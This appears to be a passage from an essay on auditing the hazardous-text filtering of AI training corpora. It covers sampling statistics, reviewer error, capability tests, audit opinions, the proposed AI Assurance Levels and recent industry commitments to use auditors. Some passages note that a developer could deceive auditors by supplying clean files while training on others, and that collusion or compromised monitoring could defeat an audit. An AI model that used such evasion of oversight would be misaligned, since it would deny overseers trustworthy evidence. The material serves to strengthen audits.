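Lawyers have a similar problem when a court orders a company to hand over every relevant email in its archives. Software often sorts the emails, and nobody reads the ones it rejects. To check the software, the lawyers can run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the rejected emails and count the relevant ones.

The developer trains on the documents that the filter judged harmless, so an elusion test of a corpus takes a random sample of the filtered corpus. The missed documents are much rarer there than in a legal review. If lawyers read 3,000 rejected emails and find nothing relevant, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% are relevant. That is at most 1,000 emails in an archive of a million, which a court might well accept. The same result for the corpus would allow up to 820,000 hazardous documents, as many as there were before filtering.

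A bad filter can also have a low elusion rate. In the running example, a filter that removed nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.1%, because hazardous text is so rare even before filtering. The auditor has to compare how much hazardous text the filter missed with how much it caught.

For database queries written in ordinary language, *SemReuse* (2026) discards records predicted not to match, then samples the discarded records to set an upper bound on the number of matches among them. This bound is the largest number of missed matches for which the probability of finding as few in the sample as were found, or fewer, is still at least a chosen level. A second sample gives a lower bound on the number of matches correctly kept. The two bounds together give a lower bound on recall, the share of all matches that the method keeps.

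The same calculation might show that a filter removed at least 750,000 hazardous documents and left at most 2,000, so its recall was at least 99.7%. Either bound could be wrong, so *SemReuse* divides the permitted chance of error between them before any sampling. If each bound is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the sample of the filtered corpus must grow from 1.23 million documents to about 1.51 million.

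### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. An auditor could try this with two classifiers. If one finds *a* hazardous documents, the other finds *b*, and *c* documents appear in both sets, the estimated total is

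*a* × *b* / *c*.

Suppose the classifiers find 6,000 and 5,000 hazardous documents, with 3,000 in common. The estimated total is 10,000. Together they found 8,000, so about 2,000 remain undetected.

The estimate of 10,000 assumes that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. Suppose the true total is 16,400 because another 6,400 documents use informal wording that neither classifier recognises. The counts and the estimate would be the same, so the auditor could not detect the error from them. Two classifiers that tend to miss the same documents will usually give an estimate that is too low, which could lead the auditor to accept a corpus that contains too much hazardous text.

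False alarms raise the estimate instead. If each classifier also flagged 1,000 harmless documents, with none in common, and nobody removed them, the estimate would rise to 14,000, which happens to be closer to the truth.

The auditor can largely avoid the problem of shared errors by replacing one classifier with people who read a random sample. If the readers find 25 hazardous documents in 1.23 million and the remaining classifier had flagged 20 of them, the classifier's recall is about 80%. With so few finds, the true figure could be from 59% to 93%. People must also read all 1.23 million documents, so the method saves no work.

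### Reviewers' mistakes

All these sample sizes are adequate only if reviewers label the documents correctly. In AS 2315, the PCAOB treats the risk of misjudging an item as negligible. That is plausible when the item is an invoice with the wrong total, but much less so when experts disagree about what counts as hazardous.

In the running example, a sample of 1.23 million documents contains about 25 hazardous ones. If reviewers wrongly flag one harmless document in 1,000, they also flag 1,230 harmless ones, and only 2% of the flagged documents are hazardous. Projecting all 1,255 onto the corpus would give a residue of about 837,000 hazardous documents, slightly more than the corpus contained before filtering.

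A second review would have to separate the 25 hazardous documents from the 1,230 false alarms. Expert readers could review all 1,255 in about a week, but they would need to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed just 2% of the false alarms, they would add about 25 documents and double the estimated residue. Even a 2% error rate may be optimistic, because the documents the first reviewers got wrong are likely to be the difficult ones.

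Missed documents are harder to notice because nobody reads them a second time. If reviewers overlook 20% of the hazardous documents they read, the detection risk for a sample of 1.23 million rises from 5% to 9%. If they overlook half, it rises to 22%. The auditor can compensate for a known miss rate by reading more documents, about 1.54 million if the rate is 20%.

The auditor could measure how often reviewers miss hazardous documents by mixing known examples into their reading. These could be documents that the filter removed and experts confirmed as hazardous. Such documents are real and plentiful, but a filter can recognise them, so reviewers may catch them more often than the hazardous documents that got through.

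A language model would probably have to do most of the first reading. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, it could read the sample for about $1,500 and the whole corpus for about $1 million. People could then review what it flagged and a random selection of what it passed. This makes the 23 years of reading affordable, but the audit's result would then depend on the model's own miss rate. The auditor should also avoid any model the developer used to build its filter.

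### Tests of the trained model

Auditors also check whether figures make sense together, which they call an analytical procedure. A hotel with 200 rooms, an average occupancy of 70% and an average price of £100 a night should take about £5.1 million a year. If it reports £6 million, the auditor asks why. This check can expose a large error without anyone looking at individual bookings.

Tests of a model's abilities could serve a similar purpose in an audit of training data. If the filter worked, the model should score poorly on questions about the filtered subject. A score much higher than expected would suggest that something had gone wrong.

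Such a test deserves more weight when its expectation is more precise. IAASB (2026) proposed a revised standard on analytical procedures in August. According to AUASB's summary of the draft, a substantive analytical procedure would need an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement, and a threshold for unexplained differences no higher than performance materiality. Less precise comparisons could still count, but only alongside tests of controls or of individual items. PCAOB similarly considers analytical procedures alone unlikely to provide enough evidence, and doesn't accept them alone for a significant risk.

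Capability tests fall well short of the draft's requirement. To meet it, the auditor would have to predict how a model trained on 1,500 surviving documents would score, and tell that score apart from one with, say, 5,000. No one knows the relation between surviving documents and ability well enough to do this. Scores also vary by chance. On a four-option test with 1,000 questions, a model that guesses can score anywhere from about 22% to 28%. The entire strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* changed one multiple-choice score by less than eight points, so chance variation could easily hide the effect of a few thousand extra documents.

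A capability test can still reveal a gross failure. If the developer trained on the unfiltered files by mistake, the model should score about as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text. The test is a valuable check on the developer's logs, file lists and definition of a document because it doesn't depend on any of them. It does need a comparison model, and training an unfiltered copy of a large model would be very expensive. The developer could instead train a pair of small models, one on a sample of the filtered text and one on a sample of the unfiltered text.

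A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because it may mean only that the model is weak. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did too badly on medical questions, even without filtering, to show whether filtering had worked. The test format also matters. Their largest models scored around chance on two medical exams after either document or token filtering. When the models had to write their own answers to health questions, token filtering made correct answers ten times rarer, while document filtering had a smaller effect. An auditor who used only the exams could have concluded that the two filters worked equally well.

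The questions also have to cover the right subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with WMDP-Bio, whose questions cover six biological topics. A model could have learned something dangerous outside those topics without affecting its score.

A completion test seems to offer more direct evidence about the corpus. The auditor gives the model the start of a document and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. Anand tried this with maths problems on seven open models and found both false positives and false negatives. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models completed 8.6% of recent competition problems word for word, and 6.2% of a set published after all seven models, which none of them could have trained on. Many of these problems end in a short, formulaic request, so a model can predict the last few words. Given 60% or less, the models completed none of these recent problems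 exactly.

The test also misses text that a model probably trained on. Anand compared the results for Olmo 3, OLMo 2's successor, with searches of the older model's corpus and of a large web collection. A looser version of the test flagged only 1 of 28 problems that appeared in the web collection, but 16 of 163 that appeared in neither source. The comparison is imperfect because Olmo 3's own corpus was not searchable and its developers had removed some of the problems from later stages of training. Still, Anand's advice to treat a negative result as weak evidence seems right. A model can also learn a dangerous fact from a document without memorising its wording, which is what an auditor would worry about most.

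A high score warrants investigation but doesn't prove that the filter failed, since the model may have inferred the answers from text that was correctly kept. The auditor could search the corpus for documents on the topics where the model did unexpectedly well, ideally after testing a small trial model and before the main training run.

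## The auditor's opinion and its limits

After testing, the auditor writes an opinion based on the evidence. Most readers will never see the samples or the filter logs, so what they learn from the audit depends largely on how the auditor words the opinion.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditing standards recognise two levels of assurance. In a financial audit, the auditor gives reasonable assurance and states a positive conclusion, for example that the accounts are fair in all material respects. In a review, the accountant gives limited assurance. A review takes less work, mostly inquiries and broad comparisons, and the accountant concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. ISAE 3000 applies the same two levels to other subjects and sets no percentage for either.

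For a corpus, the difference could be very large. Suppose a reviewer interviews the engineers, reads the filter's logs and has experts label 100,000 random documents, and the experts find none hazardous. The reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 24,600 hazardous documents remain, 12 times the limit of 2,000. A corpus exactly at the limit would produce a clean sample of this size 78% of the time. The reviewer could truthfully report that nothing came to their attention, but readers couldn't tell whether the reviewer had looked at 100,000 documents or 1.23 million. A limited assurance report on a corpus should therefore give the sample size and the smallest breach the sample was likely to reveal.

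### The four opinions

ISA 700 calls a clean opinion "unmodified", and ISA 705 covers the three alternatives. The choice among them depends on whether the auditor found a material misstatement or lacked evidence, and on whether the problem is "pervasive", which roughly means that it affects the accounts as a whole or is fundamental to understanding them.

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
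|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose materiality is £2 million and a manufacturer refuses to write off £3 million of unsaleable stock. The auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for the value of the stock. If the company left its largest subsidiary out of the accounts, the opinion would be adverse. If a fire destroyed most of the year's records, the auditor would disclaim, which means giving no opinion.

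"Pervasive" is awkward to apply to a corpus. A company's accounts contain hundreds of figures, and readers can still use most of them if one is wrong. A statement about hazardous text may contain only one figure that matters, so an error in that figure leaves readers little to rely on. Developers could make qualified opinions more useful by reporting separately on each hazard class and each source of text.

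### Four outcomes in the running example

Suppose first that the auditor reads 1.23 million random documents and finds nothing hazardous. This would ordinarily support an unmodified opinion, but here it conflicts with the developer's own figures, which imply that 16,400 hazardous documents remain. If that many remained, the chance of a clean sample would be about one in 50 billion, so luck is not a serious explanation. The corpus may have held less hazardous text than the developer assumed, or the filter may work better than its test results suggested. The reviewers may have failed to recognise hazardous text, or the developer may have supplied the wrong files. The auditor has to find out which explanation is right before signing, for instance by checking how many known hazardous documents the reviewers caught and by matching the files to the training logs.

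If the sample contains 25 hazardous documents, the whole 95% range, from 10,800 to 24,600, is far above the limit. The developer's claim to have removed all hazardous text is then materially wrong, and because it is the developer's only claim, the opinion should be adverse.

The developer can avoid an adverse opinion by claiming instead that between 10,000 and 25,000 hazardous documents remain. Or, if training has not started, it can improve the filter and run it again. The auditor would then need a new sample, because the old one came from files that the developer has replaced.

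Suppose the auditor could not examine one hazard class. This could easily happen with nuclear text because, as Brundage and colleagues note, the law often restricts who may see sensitive information about nuclear technology. If the class is a small part of the total and users have no special concern about it, a qualified opinion that excludes it seems right. That opinion is harder to justify if this is the class users fear most, where 820 hazardous documents would remain against a limit of 50. A security agency might care more about those 820 documents than about everything else in the corpus, so a disclaimer would be more honest for that reader.

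The developer might prefer to drop the unexamined class from its claim and get a clean opinion on the rest. ISAE 3000 forbids auditors from agreeing to change an engagement's terms without reasonable justification, and wanting to avoid a qualified opinion doesn't qualify.

Finally, if the developer withholds its list of data sources, the auditor can sample the files it received but cannot tell whether there were others. An undisclosed, unfiltered source equal to 1% of the corpus would be enough to exceed the limit, and no sample of the files received could reveal it. ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask management to remove the restriction and to look for the evidence elsewhere. If the auditor still cannot get the evidence and the possible effect is pervasive, it should resign where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

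Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason. This makes sense for a customer deciding how far to trust the developer, but an adverse opinion under ISA 705 requires evidence that the statement is wrong, and a refusal doesn't provide it. If the auditor resigns instead, the public may never hear about it. That could suit a developer with something to hide, so a regulator should make auditors of training data publish their reasons for resigning.

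### An opinion an auditor could defend

Suppose the developer builds a better filter and replaces its old claim with a maximum: fewer than 2,000 hazardous documents remain. The reviewers read 1.54 million documents, enough to allow for overlooking 20% of hazardous ones, and find nothing. If tests of the filter and the file list also went well, the auditor could write something like this invented example:

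> In our opinion, Example AI's statement that fewer than 2,000 hazardous documents remain in the training files of Model X is fair in all material respects. "Hazardous" follows version 3 of the attached definition, which we applied to one document at a time. We read 1.54 million randomly selected documents and found no hazardous ones. We estimate that if 2,000 or more remained, our procedures would have found at least one 95% of the time. This opinion covers only the files in the appendix as they stood on 1 March 2027, and does not address whether the model is safe. It lapses if Example AI trains the model on any other text.

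The 95% is not the chance that the statement is true, because that chance also depends on how likely the auditor assumed a breach was at the start. If the auditor assumed a 50% chance of a breach, the statement has about a 95% chance of being true, but if the auditor assumed 90%, it has only a 69% chance. The auditor should probably publish this starting assumption too.

An auditor who signed this paragraph would not be vouching for any of the following:

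- The model is safe. It could have inferred dangerous knowledge from permitted text, or it could find hazardous text with a search tool.
- No hazardous documents remain. There could be 1,999.
- None of the remaining documents is dangerous enough to matter by itself.
- The permitted documents are harmless in combination.
- A limit of 2,000 is low enough.
- The model will behave the same way after somebody retrains it.

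### The expectation gap

Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors promise only reasonable assurance. The gap would probably be wider for training data, because investors have had generations to get used to audit opinions and hardly anyone has seen one on a corpus. A customer who reads "independently audited training data" in a sales brochure could easily conclude that the model can't help anyone build a weapon.

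The paper recommends that audit reports set out their scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. A developer could publish a summary for outsiders, along with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. That confirmation may matter more than a well-written report, because most people will see only the summary. An auditor could also require the developer by contract to quote the opinion in full whenever it advertises the audit.

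Public misunderstanding explains only part of the gap, because auditors sometimes do poor work. According to Brundage and colleagues, American inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about financial auditors' box-ticking and lax attention to detail. When Enron and Wirecard collapsed, investors had good reason to think that the auditors should have done better. Teaching readers what "reasonable assurance" means won't correct audits that fail to provide it.

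### Events after the opinion

An auditor has no general duty to keep testing after signing. But if the auditor later learns of a fact that existed at signing and could have changed the report, ISA 560, the international standard on subsequent events, requires the auditor to raise it with management. If management does not act, the auditor must try to stop people from relying on the report. An event that happens after signing is different, because it doesn't make the original opinion wrong.

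If an engineer reveals a year after the audit that an unfiltered folder went into the training run, the opinion was wrong from the start and the auditor should withdraw it. If a government instead widens the definition of hazardous text, the opinion is out of date, but the auditor has no error to correct. Withdrawal also achieves less than it does in finance. Investors who learn that the accounts were wrong can sell their shares, but a government can't undo the release of a model's weights.

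Added training data is likely to be the most common problem, because developers often continue training a model after its first release. If 0.1% of unfiltered documents are hazardous, adding just 2 million of them would introduce 2,000 hazardous documents and use up the entire limit. Those 2 million documents would contain about 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the original corpus.

Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when a key assumption fails, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new review. The question is easier for a corpus than for most of what they want to audit, because the auditor can detect any addition with a list of file hashes. The auditor can also test the new text separately. To show that 8.2 million added documents contain fewer than 200 hazardous ones, the auditor would have to read about 123,000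 of them. A developer that expects to add data could reserve part of its limit for the additions.

### AI Assurance Levels

"Limited" and "reasonable" assurance can each cover many different kinds of work, and neither was designed with AI developers in mind. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | What could still go wrong |
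|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to the model and a small amount of internal information | The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to the model, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and authority to examine any area of concern | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion or compromised monitoring |
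| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, training data and inspections at short notice | Unknown evasion techniques or compromised hardware |

The paper gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, the researchers thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

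At AAL-4, auditors are supposed to be able to rule out materially significant deception. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors assume that the other side will cheat if it can. Financial auditors have never offered that level of assurance, and the paper says audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. It also acknowledges that verification provides no absolute guarantee, even at AAL-4.

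The obvious way to deceive an auditor of training data is to hand over a clean set of files and train the model on a different one. A larger sample wouldn't help, because every document in it would come from the clean set. The auditor needs evidence that the model was trained on the files provided. Brundage and colleagues include "proof of training", a cryptographic record of how a model was made, at AAL-3. This might provide the evidence if it works on very large training runs.

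The paper is inconsistent about the level at which auditors can inspect the training data. Its table of levels lists this inspection only at AAL-4, but its glossary includes training data in "white-box" access, which auditors have from AAL-3. On either reading, neither of the levels recommended for now guarantees the access an auditor would need to sample the corpus and sign an opinion like the one above. At AAL-1, the auditor receives only attestations about the training process.

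Auditors don't have to wait for AAL-3 to give an opinion on a corpus, though. Each level combines many kinds of access, but reading a random sample of text doesn't require model weights or board minutes. A developer could give auditors full access to its training files while withholding most other things.

Brundage and colleagues would probably object that narrow audits invite what they call abstraction errors, in which the auditor is right about the part examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a developer might use a clean corpus for its flagship model but train an internal research model on unfiltered text. This risk is a good reason to name the model and the files in the opinion and to stop anyone from presenting it as a verdict on the developer, but a weaker reason to give no opinion at all. The paper also concentrates on models whose weights stay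 private, and notes that only part of its framework applies to open-weight models. Filtering matters most for those models, so a separate opinion on the corpus would cover something the levels largely leave out.

### Why people believe financial auditors

A sound method alone would not persuade outsiders to trust an auditor they had never heard of. Financial auditors work within a set of institutions, which NTIA describes. These include a private body that writes American accounting rules and the PCAOB, which registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work, and investigates and punishes misconduct. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules, standards and budget. NTIA considers this arrangement relatively effective but acknowledges that it has critics.

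Nobody does either job for training data, whether writing a common definition of hazardous text or deciding how large auditors' samples must be.

Several organisations that responded to NTIA suggested copying parts of the financial system. Their ideas included oversight boards to train auditors and rule on conflicts of interest, and a requirement that public companies assess their controls over AI risk every year and have an auditor attest to the result.

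Brundage and colleagues favour a non-profit version of the PCAOB for AI. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, a government would approve its standards, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would be significantly represented on its board. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could check an audit by having a different auditor repeat the work with the same access. This would suit training data unusually well because the files don't change, so the second auditor could label the same documents and count the disagreements.

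Oversight matters partly because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm risked losing a lot of income by being strict. American law later restricted such consulting, but the client still pays for the audit. Under some rules elsewhere, an auditor's independence is in doubt when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could always stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers. A specialist firm with six equal clients would get about 17% of its fees from each.

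The shortage of experts makes this worse, because many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, but letting others on the team take part if they disclose their holdings. It also calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026. One option is for a regulator to pick the auditor and bill the developer. This would stop the developer from choosing a lenient firm, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well and enough independence to resist political pressure.

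Liability gives financial auditors another reason to be careful, because investors who lose money can sometimes sue them. This is harder to apply to hazardous text, where the damage from one attack could be many times what an audit firm is worth. Auditors might sensibly refuse to work for the riskiest developers, which most need auditing. They might also fear being sued by a developer over an honest but unwelcome result. Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, and warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable. That seems right, and it is another reason to have a standard-setter, because a court can't easily decide whether an auditor followed accepted practice until that practice has been established.

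### What six companies have promised

Outside auditors are about to become more common in AI, at least in companies' stated commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, though its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

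On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By January 31, 2027, they committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

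Neither the reported commitments nor the published extracts from the accord mention training data or materiality. As worded in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the internal controls are meant to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". A data filter runs before training begins, so a developer could argue that it falls outside the accord. The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A filter can operate as intended and still leave 16,400 hazardous documents, so an auditor could report favourably under the accord without counting them.

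The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for controls are due, whereas under ISAE 3000 an auditor should establish that suitable criteria exist before accepting the work. If the new auditors helped to write the standards, they would be judging companies against rules they had helped to design. The companies also choose their own auditors, an arrangement that caused so much trouble in finance.

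Existing law does little to fill these gaps. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive safety standards in the regulations they examined, which generally require companies to have safety policies but don't always specify what the policies must achieve. The six companies could still make their January standards useful for training data by defining hazardous text, limiting how much of it may remain after filtering, and requiring that a copy of the unfiltered corpus be kept for the auditor.
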